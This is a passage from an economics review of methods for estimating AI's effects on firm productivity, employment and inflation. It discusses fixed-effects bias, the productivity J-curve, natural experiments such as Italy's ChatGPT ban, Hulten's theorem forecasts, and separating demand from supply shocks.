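Selection can affect even randomised experiments. METR (2026) asked software developers to submit tasks and then randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 per cent for developers who had taken part in an earlier study and by 4 per cent for new recruits, but neither estimate was statistically significant. METR thinks the true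 gains were probably larger.

### Adoption at different dates

Economists often estimate the average effect of adoption with a *two-way fixed-effects* regression:

$$y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta D_{i,t} + e_{i,t}$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the logarithm of firm $i$'s productivity in year $t$, and $D_{i,t}$ equals one once the firm has adopted AI. As in the event-study regression for occupations, $\alpha_i$ removes permanent differences between firms and $\lambda_t$ removes changes common to all of them. If all adopters start in the same year, $\beta$ is an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate. If they start in different years and the benefits grow over time, $\beta$ can have the wrong sign.

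In a hypothetical example with two firms over three years, firm A adopts AI in year 2 and firm B in year 3. AI raises a firm's productivity by 2 per cent in its first year of use and by 8 per cent in its second, and nothing else changes.

| Gain from AI | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Firm B | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The average gain in the three firm-years with AI is 4 per cent, but the regression estimate is −1 per cent, the average of two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, A gains 2 points and B gains nothing, a difference of +2. From year 2 to year 3, B gains 2 points and A gains another 6. The regression subtracts A's gain from B's, which gives −4, so A's growing gains from AI lower the estimate.

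The local projections for difference-in-differences described earlier avoid this error. Rice and Guerrini use Sun and Abraham's solution instead. They group firms by the quarter in which they adopted and compare each group with firms that never adopted, at each point before and after adoption. They then average the resulting estimates. This shrinks the estimated slowdown in employment growth from 1.4 to 0.95 percentage points a year, and the slowdown in revenue growth from 2.0 to 1.1 points.

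### What the firm studies find

The longest-running question in this field is how software in general affects firms. In *Shocking Technology*, Bessen and Righi (2019) studied what happens after sudden surges in firms' hiring of software developers, which they call "IT shocks". The table compares their results with those of the AI studies.

| Study | Firms | Basis of comparison | Productivity | Employment |
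|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Over 12,000 firms in the EU and US | AI use by similar US firms, as an instrument | Output per worker up 4% | No effect |
| Ropele and Tagliabracci | Italian firms with at least 50 employees | Firms that consider AI unimportant | Value added per worker up 5.2% | No effect on the total |
| Rice and Guerrini | 13,331 listed companies | Matched companies that never adopted | No significant change in growth of revenue per worker | Growth 0.95 points a year slower |
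| Bessen and Righi | Listed firms with data from online CVs | Firms without a jump in developers at that time | Up about 5% | Up 7% |

Aldasoro and colleagues match each EU firm to US firms of the same size and sector, with similar innovation, investment, management practices and external finance. They then use the share of those US firms that have adopted AI as an instrument for the EU firm's adoption. The talent of an EU firm's managers cannot affect adoption in the US, so the instrument removes the bias that arises if firms with better managers are more likely to adopt AI. The instrument is still invalid if something else, such as better cloud software, leads US firms to adopt AI and also makes the same industry in Europe more productive. This is more likely because the survey question covers big data analytics as well as AI.

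The study attributes the 4 per cent gain to capital deepening, so total factor productivity may have risen little or not at all. The gain was concentrated in medium and large firms.

The Italian estimate has more serious weaknesses. Ropele and Tagliabracci use a survey from the third quarter of 2024, in which 11 per cent of firms said they were using AI. The question gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, so some of these firms may not use AI in the ordinary sense. The survey also did not ask when firms had started using AI. The researchers treat 2023 and 2024 as the period after adoption for every firm, so for a firm that has used AI since 2019, the "before" period includes four years of AI use. They exclude the 28 per cent of firms that planned to adopt AI within two years, although these firms would probably have been a better comparison group than firms that see no use for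 it.

Their regression also controls for sales and the number of employees. With both held constant, value added per worker can rise only if the firm keeps more of each euro of sales after paying its suppliers. The 5.2 per cent therefore measures this improvement, which could come from AI or from cheaper energy, and would miss a gain in sales per worker. *Artificial intelligence adoption*, a second Bank of Italy paper by Bellomarini, Bertolotti and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI has not yet had a significant effect on firm-level productivity, but projects a gain of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points a year over the next decade.

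Irish data for 2013–2024 also provide little evidence of a large early productivity gain. *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025) uses matching and local projections for difference-in-differences, and finds that average gains were small, delayed and short-lived. Gains were larger and lasted longer among firms that used AI for particular purposes, such as marketing, administration or computer security.

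Bessen and Righi's dates are clearer, because large software projects come in bursts. The years in which a firm's share of developers jumped made up 12 per cent of their data but accounted for 47 per cent of the growth in developer jobs. However, firms usually had a business reason for these "IT shocks", so they are not shocks in the macroeconomic sense. Danske Bank, for example, hired developers in 2007 to integrate a group of Baltic banks it had acquired, and an acquisition adds revenue and staff regardless of the software. Bessen and Righi control for changes in demand and productivity that firms can see and researchers cannot, but these controls are unlikely to capture every opportunity of this kind.

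Their model also explains why employment can rise with productivity. Suppose a firm passes lower costs on to customers, who buy $\varepsilon$ per cent more for each 1 per cent fall in price. Then

$$\text{change in employment} = (\varepsilon - 1) \times \text{change in productivity}$$

A 5 per cent productivity gain raises employment by 7 per cent if the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, is 2.4, and reduces it by 1 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is 0.8. Bessen and Righi found strong job growth in newer industries, but little or none in mature ones, where they expect demand to respond less to price.

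### From faster tasks to company accounts

Experiments on single tasks usually find larger gains. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by Alex Imas, reviews the research up to March 2026. In trials with nearly 5,000 developers at three companies, an AI coding assistant increased the number of completed code changes by 26 per cent. Consultants with GPT-4 worked 25 per cent faster on tasks that suited it, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer on a task beyond its abilities.

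When one task becomes faster, the time needed for the remaining work limits how much a firm's output can rise. If writing code takes 30 per cent of the time needed to produce a piece of software, doubling the speed of coding cuts the total time by 15 per cent and raises output per hour by 18 per cent. Even if coding took no time, output per hour would rise by only 43 per cent.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how AI tools affected the output of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. Developers who used all three generations of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, saved 180 per cent more batches of code changes and worked on 50 per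 cent more projects, but released only 30 per cent more software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen.

These figures may still reflect some selection, since developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. For the earliest tool, which completes lines of code as a developer types, Demirer and colleagues estimate that the number of saved batches rose by 36 per cent, while the company trials of the same tool found a rise of about 14 per cent. Selection could explain the difference, but so could the setting, because the trials took place inside companies and the GitHub data cover public projects.

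Rice and Guerrini used company accounts to look for productivity gains from AI. Before ChatGPT's release in the last quarter of 2022, revenue per worker grew 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at matched companies. From then on it grew 1.6 points faster, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The 3-point increase between the two periods is stronger evidence than the second estimate alone, because it is almost three standard errors if the two estimates are independent.

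They suggest that generative AI is replacing some labour and that earlier investments are starting to pay off. Their data cannot fully separate these explanations. For a company that adopted AI in 2020, the earlier period covers its first years of use and the later period covers the years that followed, so its results could have improved with experience even if ChatGPT had never appeared. Higher interest rates and cost-cutting after 2022 could also have affected adopters differently from other firms.

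### The productivity J-curve

The productivity J-curve, described earlier, predicts a dip followed by a gain, because company accounts do not usually record training and reorganisation as investment. Ropele and Tagliabracci point out that accounts do not usually record cloud computing and AI subscriptions as investment either, which may be why they found no effect of AI on investment plans.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce output worth 100 a year. AI immediately makes every worker 2 per cent more productive. But for two years, five of them redesign the firm's procedures instead of making anything to sell. Their work is worth 510 a year, but the accounts do not record it as output. In year 3 they return to their usual jobs. The new procedures, which took work worth 1,020 to develop, now earn the firm 20 per cent of that sum each year, or 204.

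| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded output per worker compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 9,690 | 510 | −3.1% |
| 2 | 9,690 | 510 | −3.1% |
| 3 | 10,404 | 0 | +4.0% |

The direct effect of AI is 2 per cent in all three years. Recorded productivity understates this effect at first and later overstates it. If the procedures become outdated and the firm does not replace them, the extra income fades and the gain falls back to 2 per cent.

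The impulse response therefore starts below zero, rises above the direct effect and then declines towards it. A study of year 3 alone would overstate the direct effect by a factor of two. A two-way fixed-effects regression is also least reliable when the effect changes this much with time since adoption, as it does in the J-curve.

Evidence from earlier computers supports the idea that productivity gains are delayed. *Computing Productivity* (2003) found that computers contributed up to five times as much to firms' productivity over five to seven years as over one year, and interpreted this as a sign of slow, costly investment in organisation. There is less evidence for AI. A failed AI project also begins with costs and no output, so an early dip in productivity does not show whether the investment was good. A later rise would, but few firms have used generative AI long enough for one to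 be measured.

### Roll-outs, bans and outages

Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem when someone other than the user decides who has access to AI. Gradual roll-outs within a company are among the best cases. Imas describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm, which introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. Agents resolved 14 to 15 per cent more issues per hour with the assistant, and less experienced agents resolved 30 to 35 per cent more. Another study relied on GitHub's coding assistant supporting only some programming languages at first, and found 37 to 55 per cent more saved code changes in projects that could use it. The evidence from a roll-out is less convincing if managers start with the teams they expect to benefit most. It also covers only the effect on the productivity of workers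 who receive the tool, which may differ from the effect on the whole firm.

A price cut could serve as an instrument because an AI company does not usually base its prices on any one customer's prospects. All customers get the lower price at once, so researchers would have to compare firms for which AI is a large expense with firms for which it is a small one. They would also need to separate the effects of price cuts from those of the new models that often accompany them, as the study of online reviews mentioned earlier does.

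Italy suddenly lost access to ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, when its data protection authority blocked the service over privacy concerns. Access returned at the end of the month. Two studies of GitHub activity reached different conclusions about the block's effects.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared over 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. Experienced developers' total output did not change systematically, though they completed slightly less routine work. Less experienced developers were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output on each of the first two days, and the difference then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky think wrong answers from ChatGPT may have been slowing them down. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring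 Digital Technology* (2023), instead emphasised that developers affiliated with an organisation were half as likely to release software in the first two working days, but soon recovered.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban. Their productivity measure, which combines new projects, saved code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 per cent in Italy relative to the other two countries. They argue that four days is too short a period to study because software development involves repeated cycles of design, coding and testing. Kreitmeir and Raschky also used a different outcome, mainly recording whether a developer produced anything on a given day, which would miss a fall in output among developers who still worked every day.

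The longer window suits the question better, but the 6.4 per cent estimate is not very reliable. The ban affected one country once, so anything else that changed coding in Italy that April would distort the estimate, however many developers the sample contains. The average also includes people who had never used ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out this limitation of such studies. If a quarter of the Italian developers were users, the fall among them would have to be about 26 per cent. This seems large, given that they could still use GitHub's own assistant or reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

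Service outages happen more often, but they are shorter. In September 2026, outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped for more than an hour, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, and all three services were back the same day. When only one service fails, users can switch to another. Outages are also not entirely random. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that disruptions to Claude clustered around surges in demand and new model releases. If developers are unusually busy on those days, a simple comparison with ordinary days understates how much the outage reduced their output.

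*AIDA* (2026) uses the activity of automated cryptocurrency traders to study well over a hundred outages lasting between one hour and a day. The table shows how many of these traders released new trading programs after an eight-hour outage, relative to the usual number.

| Day of outage | One day later | Two days later | Three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 1.23 |

Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent below normal. They were down 33 per cent on the first day, but that figure overstates the loss because the traders had only postponed some of the work. Programs already in use continued to trade, so the outage interrupted the development of new programs without affecting income from existing ones.

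Losing AI for a few days cannot show how much a firm gains from adopting it, because staff keep the skills they learned with the tool, the firm keeps its redesigned procedures, and nobody changes prices or hiring plans over a brief interruption. In the J-curve example, a week without AI in year 3 would reduce output by 1.9 per cent if the new procedures still worked without it, about half the recorded gain from adoption. If the procedures depended on AI, the loss could be much larger than the gain, because the firm would have no old routine to return to. In year 1, a week without AI could raise recorded output by 3.2 per cent if the five workers redesigning procedures went back to their usual jobs.

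## From differences between groups to effects on the whole economy

Comparisons of occupations, places or firms show how much more AI changed one group than another, but not how much it changed the total, since both groups may have gained or lost together. Estimating the total requires a further assumption, and the result depends heavily on which assumption economists choose. Two papers from 2024 applied the same formula to AI and forecast ten-year TFP gains of 0.66 per cent and 6.8 per cent.

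### One gap, three totals

Suppose the sectors exposed to AI hold 40 per cent of a country's jobs. AI reduces employment there by 1 per cent and raises it by 2 per cent in the rest of the economy, because cheaper goods leave households with more to spend. A comparison of the two groups gives −1 − 2, or −3 points, which looks like a serious loss. Yet total employment has risen:

$$0.4 \times (-1) + 0.6 \times 2 = 0.8 \text{ per cent}$$

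To see how both figures can be right, write the change that AI causes in sector $i$ as

$$g_i = a + b\,E_i$$

where $E_i$ is 1 for exposed sectors and 0 for the others. The comparison estimates $b$, which is −3. The economy-wide effect $a$ is 2, and it disappears when the researcher subtracts one group from the other. In a regression with a separate effect for each month, those monthly effects absorb it. Economists call $a$ the *missing intercept*. The effect on total employment is $a + 0.4b$.

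The employment figures of the unexposed sectors are not enough to determine $a$. If jobs there grew by 5 per cent, immigration or lower taxes may have caused most of the growth, and the comparison does not show how many of the 5 points came from AI.

The comparison gives −3 whatever the value of $a$:

| Economy-wide effect | Exposed sectors | Other sectors | Difference | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
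| +2 | −1 | +2 | −3 | +0.8% |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.2% |
| −2 | −5 | −2 | −3 | −3.2% |

In the last row, AI reduces spending everywhere, perhaps because people who fear for their jobs save more. A researcher who multiplies −3 by the 40 per cent share and reports a national loss of 1.2 per cent is assuming that the middle row is correct. That estimate is too pessimistic if the first row is correct and too optimistic if the last row is.

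Wolf (2023) notes in *The Missing Intercept* that economists accept this limitation because estimates that use only differences between groups need no assumptions about what drives the national economy. Haddad, He and colleagues (2025) find the same limitation in finance. In *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing*, they show that comparisons between similar assets can identify relative demand responses, but that identifying aggregate responses requires exogenous variation over time.

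### How AI reaches people who do not use it

| Channel | Example | What happens to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Cheaper legal advice leaves households more to spend elsewhere | The effect drops out if both groups benefit equally |
| Incomes | Laid-off staff spend less while shareholders receive more | The effect drops out if both groups lose or gain customers equally |
| Moves between sectors | A displaced bookkeeper becomes a care worker | It counts the move twice |
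| Competition | A firm with AI takes customers from one without | It counts the lost sales twice |
| Interest rates and policy | A central bank cuts rates as prices fall | The effect drops out unless one group is more sensitive to rates |

All of these channels violate the assumption that the treatment doesn't affect the untreated group (the *stable unit treatment value assumption*). If cheaper goods raise employment equally in both groups, the comparison still gives the correct relative effect but omits the shared increase (the intercept). If workers or sales move from one group to the other, the comparison also exaggerates the harm or benefit.

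Suppose an economy has 100 jobs, 40 of them in sectors exposed to AI. If 3 per cent of the exposed workers, or 1.2 people, lose their jobs and all find work in the other sectors, employment there rises by 2 per cent. Comparing the two groups gives a difference of −5 percentage points, although total employment has not changed.

Competition can distort the firm studies in the same way. Suppose half the firms in an industry adopt AI and win 2 per cent more sales, all taken from the other half, and no firm changes its staff. Sales per worker rise by 2 per cent at the adopters and fall by 2 per cent at their competitors, so a comparison shows a gain of about 4 per cent even though sales per worker across the industry have not changed. European studies of AI adoption have estimated gains of about that size. Checking whether the two groups moved in parallel before adoption would not reveal the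 problem, because these transfers begin only when firms adopt AI.

The choice of groups also affects how much of the economy-wide effect a comparison misses. When a town loses office jobs, its cafés lose customers. A comparison of towns includes this local fall in spending, while a comparison of occupations mostly omits it. Neither comparison includes the effect of a change in national interest rates.

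The economy-wide effect can change sign as a technology spreads. According to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, AI is currently absorbing resources faster than it generates returns. This may raise borrowing costs and input prices for firms that have nothing to do with AI, but the same firms could benefit if AI later makes many services cheaper. An intercept estimated in one period may therefore be wrong for the next.

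### Estimating the total directly

A local projection or VAR of national data includes every channel because the outcome is the economy-wide total. The AI patent studies use this approach. In the notation above, Gazzani and Natoli found a positive $a$ and a $b$ close to zero for employment, since jobs grew about equally in exposed and less exposed sectors.

The result holds only if the shock is unrelated to everything else that moves the economy. A comparison between groups removes the effect of a credit boom that lifts them equally, but a national regression does not. If booms typically add 1 per cent to employment in the periods when AI advances, the regression in the example would give an estimate of 1.8 per cent, although the true gain is 0.8 per cent.

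National data are also much less informative than a comparison across thousands of firms or occupations. Suppose such a comparison estimates $b$ with a standard error of 0.3 points. If 40 per cent of jobs are exposed, that adds only 0.12 points of uncertainty to the total. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from $a$. In the earlier 20-year example, the estimated national response after eight quarters had a standard error of 1.1 points, so better microdata would hardly narrow the range for the total.

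Generative AI has a short record, and its effect so far is probably small compared with ordinary fluctuations. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge its effect on aggregate productivity growth to be small up to mid-2026. Direct estimation therefore suits older kinds of AI better than generative AI, the kind most people now ask about.

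### Borrowing the intercept from a similar shock

Wolf proposes a way to combine the two kinds of evidence for shocks to private spending, such as the cheques that the US government sent to households in 2008. Economists can compare households that received a cheque with others to estimate how much more the recipients spent. The comparison omits what happened when that spending raised prices, wages and other people's incomes.

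Wolf's solution is to look at government purchases, whose national effects economists have studied for decades. Under certain conditions, an extra billion dollars of household demand has the same knock-on effects as an extra billion of government demand. He calls this *demand equivalence*. The method has three steps:

1. Use differences between households to estimate the direct rise in spending, quarter by quarter.
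2. Find a past change in government purchases, or a combination of several, that added to demand along the same path.
3. Add the response of private consumption to those purchases to the direct rise from step 1.

Suppose the cheques directly raise household spending by 50 billion dollars. Let $m$ be the fiscal multiplier, meaning the rise in output for each extra dollar of government purchases. If $m$ is 1, government purchases of 50 billion raise output by 50 billion, so private spending does not change. The missing intercept is then zero, and the total effect of the cheques on household spending is 50 billion. If $m$ is 0.6, output rises by only 30 billion because private spending falls by 20 billion. If that fall is all in consumption, the cheques raise household spending by 50 − 20, or 30 billion.

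Wolf argues that evidence on government purchases comparable to the 2008 cheques points to a multiplier of about one, so the cheques' national effect was close to their direct effect. To be comparable, the purchases should be as brief as the rise in household spending, the government must pay for both in the same way, and the central bank must react similarly to both. For the 2008 cheques, the relevant evidence comes from temporary purchases that the government financed by borrowing and the central bank did not offset.

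The two kinds of spending are equivalent under three assumptions: households and the government buy the same goods, they borrow and lend at the same interest rate, and both kinds of spending change people's willingness to work by the same amount. Wolf simulated economies that break these assumptions. In nearly all of them, his method missed some of the private spending that the shock displaced, so he recommends treating its result as an upper bound. The bound is close to the true effect when the extra spending is temporary and little of it goes abroad.

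Wolf extends the method to investment, so a researcher could use it to estimate how data-centre construction affects total demand, which is one part of the AI question. That construction lasts for years and depends heavily on imported equipment, so the upper bound might be well above the true effect.

Borrowing the intercept from evidence on government purchases does not work for AI's effect on productivity, because those purchases add to demand but do not make an accountant faster. A researcher would instead need national evidence on a technology shock. The studies described earlier disagree about whether hours worked rise or fall after such a shock, so the borrowed intercept could be negative or positive.

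### Letting a model supply the intercept

An economist can also write equations for how wages, prices and employment respond to AI, set their parameters from existing evidence and calculate the total effect on the economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Anthropic Institute, uses this method. In its model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030, productivity rises, and displaced workers must look for jobs in other occupations.

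In the "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and 0.1 points to the unemployment rate. In the "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP then grows by 15 per cent a year, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

The same equations produce both outcomes, so most of the difference comes from the scenarios' assumptions about how fast AI improves and spreads and how much it disrupts work. The model is useful for working out what a given pace of automation would imply, but it provides no independent evidence about which pace to expect.

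The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth* uses a model of many industries that buy from each other, and combines experimental estimates of AI's benefits with exposure to AI and its likely adoption. It estimates that over ten years AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points a year to labour productivity growth.

### Adding up cost savings

A simpler approach needs no model of individual industries. According to *Hulten's theorem*, named after the economist Charles Hulten, a small cost saving in one activity raises the economy's TFP by

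$$\text{size of the activity relative to GDP} \times \text{proportional cost saving}$$

If an economy with a GDP of 20 trillion dollars spends 100 billion on an activity and AI makes it 10 per cent cheaper, the saving is 10 billion, or 0.05 per cent of GDP.

The theorem assumes that markets already put each worker and machine to its most valuable use, so a worker whom AI frees from one task can produce output worth her wage in another. A fall in price benefits buyers as much as it costs sellers, so the two effects cancel out in the total. Firms will also rearrange production around the cheaper activity, but the extra benefit is negligible when the saving is small.

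The two forecasts from 2024 both use a version of this formula. One is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs side by side. AI affects a certain share of GDP, firms find it profitable to automate some of that share, and they save a proportion of the labour cost. The last step multiplies by labour's share of value added, because the saving applies only to labour. With Acemoglu's numbers, the gain over ten years is

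$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 = 0.0066$$

or 0.66 per cent. Aghion and Bunel's numbers give

$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.57 = 0.068$$

or 6.8 per cent. The last column of the table starts from Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent and changes one input at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
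| Share of those tasks that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The inputs are multiplied together, so moderate disagreements about them produce a tenfold gap. Most of the gap comes from disagreement over how much work AI can do and how much of that work firms will give it. The saving on each task, which experiments measure most directly, accounts for a factor of only 1.5, so more experiments of that kind would do little to settle the disagreement.

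Korinek and colleagues use similar inputs, and their three scenarios span an even wider range, with cumulative TFP gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 per cent over six years. Even the modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year total in six years. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40 per cent of current GDP, halfway between the two figures in the table, and that it will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. The projected boost to annual growth is strongest in the early 2030s and then fades, and GDP is 3.7 per cent higher by 2075.

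### What Hulten's theorem assumes about displaced workers

Calculating these totals requires assuming a value for the missing intercept. Suppose AI lets a country produce the same output with 1 per cent fewer hours of work, and labour earns 60 per cent of income. Hulten's theorem gives a gain of 0.6 per cent. GDP rises by that amount if all the freed workers find jobs at their old wages. If only half do, GDP rises by about 0.3 per cent. If none do, GDP stays the same, total hours fall by 1 per cent, and output per hour rises by about 1 per cent.

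A forecast of TFP can therefore be accurate even if GDP and employment turn out lower than expected. This matters most in the first few years, when displaced workers are still looking for jobs. Over a decade, full re-employment is a more reasonable assumption, provided AI does not keep displacing workers faster than they can find new jobs.

The formula can also understate the gain, because it counts only cost savings on existing tasks. TPRI (2026), a technology policy group at Boston University, objects to treating automation as machines doing the same things in the same way. AI can also improve quality and make new products possible. The formula omits a new drug, for example, because the drug doesn't make any existing task cheaper. Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent is best read as an estimate for AI that reduces the cost of a limited set of existing tasks.

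### The software-engineering channel

Software is a good place to apply these methods in more depth because developers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*, a September 2026 working paper by Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, examines the size of AI's effect on the economy through software. Any estimate of that effect has to link faster coding to more software, and more software to national output.

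*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides evidence on the first step. The study covers 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different dates. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to software output or employment. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which colleagues check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

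Suppose the pay of everyone who produces software equals 2 per cent of GDP and, as in the earlier example, doubling the speed of coding cuts the labour needed for a piece of software by 15 per cent. By Hulten's theorem, TFP rises by 0.3 per cent (0.15 × 2). If longer reviews use up a third of the time saved, the gain falls to 0.2 per cent. A researcher who mistook the doubling of coding speed for a doubling of software output per developer would put the labour saving at 50 per cent and the TFP gain at 1 per cent.

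Cheaper software should also lead other firms to install more of it. That extra capital raises output per hour beyond the initial rise in TFP, which helps explain why the OECD's range for labour productivity is higher than its range for TFP. The 0.2 per cent already includes users' savings on the software they were buying before, so adding those savings separately would count them twice.

As in Bessen and Righi's model, the effect on developers' jobs depends on how strongly demand for software responds to price. TPRI reports that real software output has been growing by about 9.3 per cent a year, much faster than productivity, so the number of developers has kept rising even though each piece of software needs fewer of them. Lower prices may not have caused the growth in demand, because firms might have bought much of the extra software anyway as they moved more of their business online.

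## The data-centre investment boom and the aggregate productivity figures

AI currently affects the US economy in two ways. Companies are spending heavily on data centres, which increases demand for builders, chips and electricity. Other firms use the AI that runs there, which may increase how much the economy can produce. Either can raise GDP, so strong growth does not show that AI is making anyone more productive. Federal Reserve economists think most of the recent pickup in US productivity growth predates generative AI. Some evidence from individual industries suggests otherwise, but the national figures are too noisy to resolve this soon.

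### Separating demand from supply

A *demand shock* makes people or firms want to buy more, which raises output and prices. A favourable *supply shock* lets firms produce more at lower cost, which raises output and lowers prices, or at least slows their rise.

Economists use this difference in a method called *sign restrictions*. They generate thousands of ways to split a VAR's forecast errors into unrelated shocks, all of which fit the data equally well. They keep those in which one shock moves output and prices in the same direction (demand) and another moves them in opposite directions (supply), then report the range of impulse responses across the ones they kept.

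| Event | Output | Prices | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies build more data centres | Up | Up | Demand |
| AI lowers the cost of legal or design work | Up | Down | Supply |
| Households expect AI to make them richer and spend more now | Up | Up | Demand |
| Data centres use up memory chips that carmakers need | Down at carmakers | Up | Unfavourable supply |

The remaining range can be very wide. Suppose the forecast errors for output and prices are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 per cent. Both of these splits reproduce those facts and satisfy the sign restrictions:

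| | Demand shock: output | Demand shock: prices | Supply shock: output | Supply shock: prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | +0.94 | +0.34 | +0.34 | −0.94 |
| Split B | +0.34 | +0.94 | +0.94 | −0.34 |

If output is 1 per cent above forecast in a quarter and prices are 0.5 per cent above, demand accounts for all of the extra output under split A, but for only 0.28 percentage points under split B, with supply accounting for the other 0.72. More data would not show which split is right, because both fit equally well.

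AI makes demand and supply shocks harder to tell apart because the same event can cause both. Suppose a new model leads cloud companies to build more data centres, which raises output by 0.5 per cent and prices by 0.4 per cent. The model also cuts costs at other firms, which raises output by another 0.5 per cent and lowers prices by 0.3 per cent. In total, output rises by 1 per cent and prices by 0.1 per cent, which looks like a demand shock even though half of the extra output came from supply. A VAR could in principle separate the two halves, but only if demand and supply shocks are unrelated. If advances in AI regularly cause both, each estimated shock will be a mixture of the two.

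The sign restrictions also cannot distinguish a data-centre boom from a tax cut, because both raise output and prices. Adding data-centre spending and computer imports to the VAR would help separate them. One could also assume, as Galí did, that only the supply shock changes productivity permanently, but estimating permanent effects takes decades of data.

Using AI may not lower prices. In Abo-Zaid's model, AI cuts costs, but it also requires scarce computing power and energy and can help firms charge more. Abo-Zaid cites a study by Adams and colleagues in which firms that adopted AI pricing tools increased their markups faster. If these effects are strong enough, output and prices both rise even without a construction boom, and the sign restrictions misclassify AI use as a demand shock.

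### An estimate of AI's effect on inflation

Abo-Zaid does not use sign restrictions. The main estimates come from a regression of US inflation on the change in the AI index in the same quarter:

$$\pi_t = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta Z_t + u_t$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the annualised rise in the GDP deflator (the average price of everything the country produces). The index $Z_t$ averages four standardised series: investment in computers, software and research; the services of the capital built up through such investment; data-centre construction; and AI patents. AI's "contribution" to inflation in a quarter is the estimated $\beta$ multiplied by that quarter's change in the index.

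From 2014 to the third quarter of 2025, the full index contributes an average of 0.20 percentage points a year. Controlling for supply bottlenecks, energy prices, government transfers, tariffs and the Federal Reserve's balance sheet reduces this to 0.16 points. Patents alone contribute close to zero, while capital services alone contribute more than 1 point. This pattern fits the idea that building for AI raises prices now while inventions do not. However, patent counts are a noisy measure, which would also push their estimated effect towards zero.

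Abo-Zaid describes the estimates as associations, not causal effects. They are also less certain than the 90 per cent band suggests. The band around the 0.20 runs from 0.12 to 0.28, but its calculation uses only the quarter-to-quarter variation in the contributions and treats $\beta$ as known, so it measures how steadily the index rose. It would exclude zero even if the link between the index and inflation were a coincidence, as long as the index kept rising. This also explains why the lower limit is about 60 per cent of the estimate with or without controls, for both consumer prices and the GDP deflator.

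The capital-services results suggest that the method measures something other than AI. In a version with local projections, the estimated effect of AI capital was to raise the price level by 92 per cent between 2007 and 2025, more than the whole rise in US prices. The series includes all software, computers, communications equipment, research and business buildings, so most of it has little to do with AI. It also grows faster in booms, when inflation tends to be higher anyway.

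Abo-Zaid also compares industries, and finds that after late 2022 producer prices rose about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. This comparison avoids some of the problems of the national regression, but it measures only a difference between groups, and pandemic supply problems were fading faster in some industries than in others. A European study by Borowski and colleagues, which Abo-Zaid cites, found that producer prices rose more slowly where AI adoption was higher.

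### How GDP counts a data centre

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports:

$$Y = C + I + G + X - M$$

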